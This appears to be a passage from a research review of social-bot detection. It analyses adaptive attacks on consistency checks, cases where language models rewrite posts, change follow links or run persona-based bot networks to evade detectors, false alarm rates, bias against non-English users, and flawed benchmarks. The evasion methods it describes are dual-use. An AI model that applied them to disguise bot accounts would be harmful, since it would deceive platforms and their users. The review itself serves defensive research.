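The comparison network has no answer for two false sources, and Yang and colleagues left attacks on several sources to future work.

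### Attacks aimed at the check

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after seeing the complete defence. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker may use everything known about the defence, within the agreed threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences for machine-learning models and got past all thirteen, although the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks.

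One of these defences was a consistency check for speech recognition. It transcribes a whole recording, transcribes the first part separately, and flags the recording if the two transcripts don't match where they overlap. Its designers had tried a similar attack with little success. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a recording that minimised two errors together:

L(whole recording, false sentence) + L(first part, start of false sentence)

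The attack produced the false sentence and passed the check every time. The check raised the median change to the sound by about 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

That attacker controlled both of the transcripts being compared, because they came from the same recording. A bot operator has the same control when a detector compares the profile description with the posts, since the operator writes both. Comparing the posts with the account's human followers should be harder to defeat, because the operator can't choose those followers freely.

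Another of the thirteen defences shows how easily a weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Its designers reported that this group of image classifiers kept 48% accuracy under attack. Tripling the size of the attack's steps cut accuracy to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts with a second search method brought it to zero. As in the BotSSCL test, the first result depended as much on the attack's search as on the defence.

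### Planning activity and contacts together

Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2022), in *Socialbots on Fire*, trained simulated bots to spread news without being removed. One program chose whether to tweet, retweet, reply or mention, and a second chose which user to win over as a follower. The two shared a reward that grew with the number of people the bot could reach and how long it survived. A random forest detector with an F1 of about 90% examined the account after every 20 actions.

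Le and colleagues tested the trained bots on 90 real networks of Twitter users who had shared news articles. 98% of the bots were still undetected when they had gained every user as a follower. The figure was 64% when a standard method for maximising influence chose the followers, and 56% when the bot pursued the most popular users first. The trained bots started with ordinary users. Popular users could take three interactions to win over, and the extra interactions changed the activity pattern that the detector examined.

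The bots therefore learned to choose contacts in a way that protected their activity data. But the detector used only ten activity statistics, such as the ratio of retweets to tweets, and ignored wording and links, so the bots had only one modality to disguise. The simulation also let the bots win over any user by interacting enough, which removes the main difficulty of getting human followers. *RoBCtrl* trains cooperating programs too, but they change only links.

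### Rewriting posts and changing follows

In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested changes to text and follow links, separately and together. They used Llama-2-70B and ChatGPT to disguise bots in TwiBot-20. The models rewrote posts, chose a new account for the bot to follow, or chose one to unfollow. A bot's operator can make all of these changes without anyone else's consent. The profile numbers stayed the same.

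The table shows the change in percentage points for two detectors. BotRGCN started with 73.7% accuracy and an F1 of 76.6 on a 100-point scale. The ensemble started with 89.9% accuracy. It takes the majority vote of five versions of ChatGPT, trained on 1,000 labelled accounts using different combinations of metadata, text and links.

| Change to the bots | BotRGCN accuracy: Llama-2 / ChatGPT | BotRGCN F1: Llama-2 / ChatGPT | Ensemble accuracy: Llama-2 / ChatGPT |
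|---|---|---|---|
| Text: simple request | −0.2 / −1.8 | +2.2 / −2.1 | −1.4 / −0.3 |
| Text: with human examples | −0.5 / −2.9 | +1.8 / −2.8 | −1.6 / −0.9 |
| Text: guided by a classifier | −1.5 / −3.5 | +1.3 / −5.1 | −4.9 / −1.3 |
| Text: guided by style differences | −0.9 / −2.1 | +2.1 / −1.4 | −0.8 / −2.2 |
| Links: follow | −0.6 / −2.2 | +1.9 / −2.5 | −3.2 / −2.0 |
| Links: unfollow | −8.4 / −9.5 | −4.5 / −13.7 | −3.6 / −3.5 |
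| Links: follow and unfollow | −14.1 / −10.5 | −22.7 / −8.1 | −3.1 / −2.1 |
| Text, links or both, as the model judges best | −5.3 / −12.2 | −10.3 / −12.8 | −3.4 / −2.6 |
| Text and links | −16.6 / −9.6 | −20.2 / −13.9 | −4.9 / −0.5 |

When Llama-2 changed only the links, BotRGCN's F1 fell from 76.6 to 53.9, a relative drop of 29.6%, which is the study's headline figure. Changing the text as well lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points but raised F1 by 2.5 points. With ChatGPT, changing both reduced accuracy less than changing the links alone, but reduced F1 more. The experiment therefore does not clearly show that changing both does more damage.

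If 54% of the test accounts were bots, as in TwiBot-20's standard test set, BotRGCN caught about 80% of the bots before the attack, about 44% after Llama-2 changed the links, and about 51% after it changed both the links and the text. An operator would therefore have hidden slightly more bots by changing only the links. However, the same calculation suggests that the share of humans wrongly flagged rose from about 33% to 47% when Llama-2 rewrote only the bots' posts in response to a simple request. This is a surprisingly large change, given that the human accounts were not altered, so small differences in the table may have other causes.

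Feng and colleagues built the combined attack by making the text and link changes separately and then merging them, without checking whether the new follows were consistent with the new posts. No text change lowered BotRGCN's accuracy by more than 3.5 points, so altering the text could add little to the combined attack.

The ensemble lost no more than 4.9 points under any attack, although it has no consistency check. Four of its five members used metadata, which the attack did not change. However, the combined attack raised its members' calibration error by an average of 28%. That would be a problem for a detector like CSC, which compares calibrated scores.

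The paper also reports large drops in performance for BotPercent, but those results may belong to another detector. BotPercent's starting accuracy and F1 match those of the text model RoBERTa elsewhere in the paper, and it is presented in the table as unable to read links.

### Personas that fit together from the start

An operator can keep a bot's altered features consistent with one another by giving a language model a persona and having it write everything to fit. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) built the BotSim-24 dataset this way. GPT-4o-mini ran 1,000 bots in a simulation of six Reddit news forums, alongside the records of 1,907 real users. Each bot had an age, education, location and political outlook, and could look up its earlier posts. Its activity counts followed the statistics of real users. The bots spread disinformation on three news topics and discussed other news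 as cover.

An older text detector reached 50.8% accuracy on these accounts, and the best metadata detector reached 77.5%. BotRGCN, which also used links, reached 89.9%. Qiao and colleagues trace part of this success to a flaw in the simulation. They had collected the human data beforehand, so no human in the dataset replies to a bot. A detector that uses the direction of links can learn to recognise accounts that humans never answer. Real bots get some replies, so this clue would be weaker on a real platform.

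Later results suggest that the personas were less convincing than the 50.8% implies. Qian and colleagues tested CSC on the same dataset after removing names and the bots' character settings. Their text detector had an F1 of 0.994, and a detector that used behaviour and links had 0.987. Combining them with CSC's method raised F1 to 0.998, but the separate detectors had left almost no room for a consistency check to help. A stronger language model probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a RoBERTa detector in the BotSim study reached only 67.6% accuracy. The CSC test included profile text, which may have contained much of the evidence.

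TRACE-Bot also relied heavily on profile data. Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy on BotSim-24 fell from 97.5% to 78.3% without that data. Accuracy was 79.5% using only estimates of whether a language model had written the posts, and 55.0% using only the order of posts and replies. The bots' profiles may have matched their posts but still differed from real users' profiles. An ordinary profile detector can find that difference, but a check for mismatches between profiles and posts would miss it.

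It is unclear how well this would carry over to other bots, since one program created all the profiles in BotSim-24. TRACE-Bot's designers tested its robustness only by varying the amount of training data and the ratio of bots to humans, not by deliberately altering accounts. They also list 1,906 bots and 1,000 humans in BotSim-24, roughly the reverse of the original figures, so the accounts they count as detected bots may be humans.

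Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied the real bots in Fox8-23, which appeared to use ChatGPT. The accounts formed a dense cluster and replied to and retweeted one another. This coordination exposed them, but classifiers for machine-written text could not distinguish them from humans. Qiao and colleagues note that these bots had accidentally revealed themselves in their tweets, so the sample probably leaves out more careful operators.

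Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, tried to remove this weakness as well. Their system, GraphMind, learns from chains of follows between real people, then has 1,000 bots follow one another in similar patterns, favoring those with similar profiles. It also varies how often the bots like or reply to each other according to how close they are supposed to be. Two bots were on average 4.77 follows apart, compared with 4.7 for two people in a large human network.

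| Version of the botnet | BotRGCN accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither method | 87.5% |
| Human-like follows | 79.8% |
| Human-like follows and varied interactions | 72.4% |

GraphMind needs no human followers, because all of these links are between the operator's own accounts. The links also fit the accounts' profiles, so a check that compares links with profiles might find nothing wrong. None of the detectors in the study had such a check. Bu and colleagues compare their results with BotRGCN's 89.9% on BotSim-24, but that figure matches the one in the BotSim paper, where BotRGCN was trained on BotSim-24. Bu and colleagues say they trained their detectors on TwiBot-22, so it is fairer to compare the versions of GraphMind in their table with each other.

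### Stolen accounts

An attacker who hijacks an account doesn't need to invent a persona. The profile, old posts and followers all belong to the same real person, so they are normally consistent, and a few new posts barely change the account as a whole. Suppose someone steals a hiker's account with 1,500 posts and adds 90 posts about hiking and 10 about cryptocurrency. Only 0.6% of the account's posts are then about cryptocurrency. If a detector uses only the latest 200 posts, the share is 5%, which is still easy to overlook.

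Comparing the account with its own past gives a clearer result. None of its first 1,500 posts mentioned cryptocurrency, but 10 of the last 100 do. Its hours of activity, its language or the accounts it contacts may change on the same date. This is also a consistency check, but across time rather than across modalities. An aged account that has been bought can show the same kind of break if the buyer uses it differently from the previous owner.

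The detector needs dated posts and, ideally, dated links. A dataset that records only who follows whom at one moment doesn't show when a group of suspicious accounts began to follow the hiker. Even with dates, a break doesn't prove that someone stole the account, because people change jobs, move abroad and become interested in elections. A patient thief could also raise the share of cryptocurrency posts gradually, so that each month looks much like the one before.

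### The missing test

No published test appears to include an attacker who knows about a bot detector's consistency check and tries to defeat it. The replacement tests for BotMoE and CSC did not include a search for changes that would pass the check, and the detectors that BoCloak attacked had no such check.

A useful experiment would compare two detectors that differ only in whether they measure agreement between modalities. Both would use the same modalities and training data, including some altered accounts. The researchers would set each threshold so that both detectors wrongly flag the same share of unaltered humans. They would then attack both detectors using the same set of bots, all of which both detectors normally catch.

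The attack should change one modality, then two, then all three. When it changes more than one, the replacements should sometimes come from one human and sometimes from several. The material is equally genuine either way, but only replacements from several humans are likely to mix hiking posts with a football fan's profile. If the consistency check improves detection only on these mixed accounts, it is detecting mismatches, and an operator can avoid it by copying one person.

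The adaptive attack would then search for the cheapest set of changes that gets a bot x past the whole detector:

minimise cost(x′), subject to s(x′) < t

where x′ is the altered account, s is the final score, including the effect of the check, and t is the threshold. The attacker could not add human followers or change the creation date, and the bot would still have to deliver its message. The researchers should run several search methods and count a bot as evading detection if any of them succeeds, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends. They should also repeat the test with an attacker who can't see inside the detector.

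Success rates alone could hide a benefit of the consistency check. If nearly every bot eventually evades both detectors, but the check raises the typical cost of evasion from $50 to $500, it would still deter an operator who runs thousands of accounts. It probably would not deter that operator if the cost rose by only 12%, which is how much the size of the change increased in the speech-recognition attack.

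## False alarms and the limits of the test data

Consistency checks can also flag real people, whose accounts are often inconsistent. Suppose a nurse moves from Ljubljana to Dublin and opens a pottery shop. She still calls herself a nurse in her profile, and she advertises handmade gifts there with a line from a template that hundreds of other shops use. She writes to old friends in Slovenian and to customers in English, and most of the accounts she follows are hospitals. Her husband posts about football from the same account, and a scheduling program publishes shop news at nine every morning. A detector could find mismatches between the account's profile, its posts and the accounts it follows, although two real people run it.

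Whether scheduled posts make an account a bot depends on the definition. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot. If the people who label the test data call such accounts human, the detector's false positive rate rises even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

In *FATe of Bots*, Ng, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that people in parts of Southeast Asia and Africa often use social media collectively or to earn money. They warn that detectors trained mostly on Western accounts may treat this as a sign of automation. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that BIC may similarly classify people as bots because they behave unusually, and recommend that users and experts supervise such detectors.

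### Why rare bots make false alarms common

Suppose 5% of a platform's accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of humans. Among 10,000 accounts, it catches 450 of the 500 bots and flags 475 of the 9,500 humans. Only 450 of its 925 flags, or 49%, are correct. In general,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

where b is the share of accounts that are bots, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. The same detector would have a precision of 76% if 15% of accounts were bots, and 95% if half were.

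Test sets usually have a much higher share of bots than platforms are thought to have. In Katyal's test set, 43% of the accounts were bots. The table shows what his error rates would mean if the share were 5%.

| Evidence used | Bots caught | Humans flagged | Precision in the test set | Precision with 5% bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 67.8% | 13.0% | 80% | 22% |
| Account history | 88.2% | 3.4% | 95% | 58% |
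| Both | 89.8% | 2.2% | 97% | 69% |

The 69% figure is uncertain because the combined model flagged only nine humans. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

AUC does not show this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common bots are. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, then the most popular bot detector in social science, on 4,134 accounts, 40% of them bots. When they resampled the data so that 15% were bots, Botometer's AUC stayed at 0.85, but its average precision across thresholds fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

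Qian and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for CSC on TwiBot-22. However, its accuracy of 72.5% and F1 of 0.596 imply that it wrongly flagged at least 13% of the humans in the test set, unless bots made up more than 40% of the accounts. At those error rates, fewer than one in five flagged accounts would be bots on a platform where bots make up 5% of accounts. A platform would probably choose a higher threshold than CSC's, which maximises F1.

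### What a consistency check would have to achieve

Suppose adding a consistency check to the detector in the first example catches 25 more bots, raising recall from 90% to 95%. Precision would fall below 49% if the check also flagged more than 26 additional humans, or about 0.3% of the humans in the example.

Keeping precision constant may be too strict a standard, since a platform might accept more false alarms to catch more bots. But the consistency check helps only if it flags fewer additional humans than lowering the detector's threshold would to catch the same number of additional bots. For example, if either method would catch 25 more bots, but the check would flag 100 more humans and the lower threshold would flag 200, the check is the better choice.

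The check could also clear humans whose evidence fits together well. The number of humans flagged would have to fall from 475 to 50 for 90% of the flags to be correct, assuming the same 450 bots were caught. That is a false positive rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the original.

The average false positive rate can barely change even when the check harms people like the potter. If 500 of the 9,500 humans have strongly mismatched evidence and the check flags an extra 10% of them, the overall false positive rate rises by only about half a percentage point. But those 50 extra false positives are about twice the 26 that would keep precision constant.

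None of the papers that introduced BIC, BotMoE, RMNP and CSC appears to report a false positive rate for humans with mismatched evidence. Qian and colleagues come closest. For each level of disagreement, they counted the decisions that CSC's inconsistency expert corrected and those it changed from right to wrong, but they don't say how many of either were about human accounts. Repeating their analysis with only the human accounts would provide much of the missing information.

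### Who gets flagged

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's experiment also gives fairly direct evidence that false alarms vary with language. They tested Botometer on US and German members of parliament, mixing each group with the same 928 bots. The AUC was 0.93 for the US group and 0.77 for the German one. Since the bots were the same, the difference must come from the humans. Botometer gave the German politicians more bot-like scores, even though this version of the score was supposed to be independent of language. The data are from 2019 and politicians are not typical users, but these accounts were almost certainly genuine.

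Ng and colleagues tested a newer multilingual detector, BotBuster, on nine datasets. Its average accuracy was 98.7% for users who wrote mainly in English and 96.9% for the others, so its error rate was more than twice as high for the others. Two of the nine rows of results have the same accuracies and the same share of non-English users, but in one of them the shares of the two groups add up to only 68.5%, so part of that row is probably a copying error. Without that row, accuracy for the non-English group rises to about 97.5%, and the error rate is still about twice as high.

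These accuracies do not show whether the extra errors were humans flagged as bots or bots that BotBuster missed. The study doesn't report false positive rates by language and didn't test dialects, although Katyal cites it, under the wrong authors' names, as detailed evidence that false positives fall more heavily on non-English speakers and users of minority dialects. BotBuster's scores are also surprisingly high. It reached over 97% on the Gilani dataset, where the best published accuracy had been about 86%, so its training data may have included some of the test accounts.

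Of 51 detectors that Ng and colleagues surveyed, 48 were trained on data from X and 43 used posts mainly in English.

A false alarm can lead to a user losing their account. Ng and colleagues read 60 Reddit threads that might contain complaints about Instagram, Facebook or Twitter mistaking users for bots, and found 41 relevant posts. Thirty mentioned consequences, and in 17 of these the user had lost access or had trouble logging in. Nine mentioned appeals; five of those users had no way to appeal and four had received no reply. People who quickly recover an account are less likely to post about it, so these numbers illustrate the harm but don't measure how common it is.

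### When one question is enough

A detector can score well on a benchmark without learning much about bots. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* by training small decision trees, which use at most four yes/no questions to classify an account. They also trained a random forest, a larger model, on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. The last column gives the random forest's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of bots and humans it classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

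| Dataset | Most questions asked | Small tree's accuracy | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 3 | 98% | 99% | 83% |
| Cresci-17 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| Caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| Gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| RTbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

In Cresci-17, humans and bots can be told apart by checking whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from earlier research on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all used the word. In TwiBot-20, checking whether an account is verified works because the dataset's creators started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

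On TwiBot-20, BotMoE's accuracy is 87.8%, less than six points above what the verified badge achieves alone. The badge is one of BotMoE's metadata fields, and accounts can now buy it.

TwiBot-20 also excludes unverified accounts if the crowd workers disagreed too much about the label. Many of those accounts probably belonged to ordinary people with confusing profiles. If so, the dataset leaves out some of the humans whom a consistency check is most likely to flag, and any false positive rate measured on it will be too low.

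The larger model did well on Cresci-15 and Cresci-17 when they were left out of training, but those two datasets share some accounts. On the other four datasets, it was barely better than guessing. It used only four numbers (followers, accounts followed, posts and list memberships), so a detector with more evidence might transfer better. But RMNP, which also uses text and links, did no better than guessing on Cresci-15 after training on TwiBot-20. A literature review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), cites a 2022 study in which detectors lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

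Cresci and Yang's paper partly replies to Hays and colleagues, and several of its authors had helped to build the datasets or Botometer. Cresci, Yang and their co-authors call it unfair to compare a small decision tree trained on one dataset with a general detector tested on the same data, especially if the tree uses a feature that also determined the labels, such as verified status. They also object that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts, and ignored methods that look for coordinated groups. But they accept that small trees can expose biases in datasets.

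The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Hays and colleagues say that their trees would not make useful detectors. The objection about verified status also applies to BotMoE, which uses the same field, and every detector discussed here that has a consistency check learned from labelled accounts. The reply is therefore a better defence of bot detection in general than of these detectors' benchmark scores.

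*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), by Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, goes much further, concluding that studies relying on Botometer had merely investigated false positives and artefacts. Gallwitz and Kreil added that they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues respond that this judges a whole field by one detector, and that the pair changed their criteria for labelling bots within the same study. The botnet in Fox8-23, described later, is also a plausible example of what they had not found.

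### What researchers can test in 2026

In 2023, Twitter ended the free data access that most of this research depended on. Some older datasets contain only account IDs, so researchers had to download the profiles and posts again to use them. Even before access ended, Hays and colleagues left out two such datasets because too much time had passed. Katyal could not compare his models with Botometer, which needs live Twitter data, and did not obtain the full TwiBot datasets, which require an application.

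The change also affects organisations that monitor platforms. *Detecting the Undetectable*, by the anti-hate network INACH, says the network used account data to identify bots until its supplier stopped providing profile information. In 2025 it switched to measuring the entropy of accounts' behaviour, which works across languages and platforms. Without profiles, INACH can't check whether an account's profile fits its posts. The *Glossary Entry on “Social Bots”* (2025) from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, adds that researchers cannot repeat earlier studies of bots' influence under the same conditions.

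Recent studies still use old accounts. In March 2026, La Gatta and colleagues trained most of their detectors on TwiBot-20, Cresci-17 and Caverlee-2011. Collection of the spam accounts in Caverlee-2011 began in December 2009. In October 2026, *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* used 30,000 accounts from TwiBot-22, balanced between bots and humans. Precision on a balanced sample is a poor guide to precision on a platform where bots are rare.

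The labels in TwiBot-22 create another problem for testing consistency checks. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), the dataset's creators labeled accounts by combining eight hand-written rules with the outputs of seven feature-based classifiers. If most of these missed a disguised bot, the dataset may list it as human. A consistency check that correctly flagged the bot would then be recorded as raising a false alarm.

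Labelled accounts run by language models are also hard to find. Katyal says that no public dataset of confirmed cases with manual labels exists. Fox8-23 comes close, but its bots had accidentally revealed themselves, while BotSim-24 contains simulated bots. Neither can be used to measure how often a check would catch a careful operator with a purchased badge.

MISBOT is a newer dataset that broadens the range of accounts available for testing beyond X and Reddit. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) introduced it with labels for bots and misinformation, along with images, videos, comments and reposts. It has no friend links, so researchers can compare posts with interactions but can't test all three modalities together. A program labeled the bots about as accurately as crowd workers, but MISBOT's creators say the program may have missed several.

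### What platforms disclose

Platforms could measure false alarms much better than outside researchers, but they publish rules about automation and little about how they detect it. Ng and colleagues compared the policies of four platforms. X allows helpful, informative or entertaining bots but bans spam, deception and aggressive following. TikTok bans automated likes and reviews but lets people schedule posts with its own tool. The potter can learn from these policies whether she may schedule her shop news, but not whether scheduling it makes the platform more likely to flag her.

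Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a bot operator who knows which features matter can change them. Ng and colleagues suggest explaining decisions through general patterns and examples without revealing how much each feature matters. A platform could also publish its false positive rate by language, or the share of appeals that succeed, without helping operators much.

Even the number of bots is disputed. Twitter claimed that bots made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" users, but Elon Musk, while negotiating to buy the company, said the figure was much higher. Hays and colleagues note that platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent the number. X releases selected sets of accounts it has removed for taking part in influence operations. These can provide examples of manipulation that X caught, but they cannot show how many operators it missed or how many real people it removed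 by mistake.
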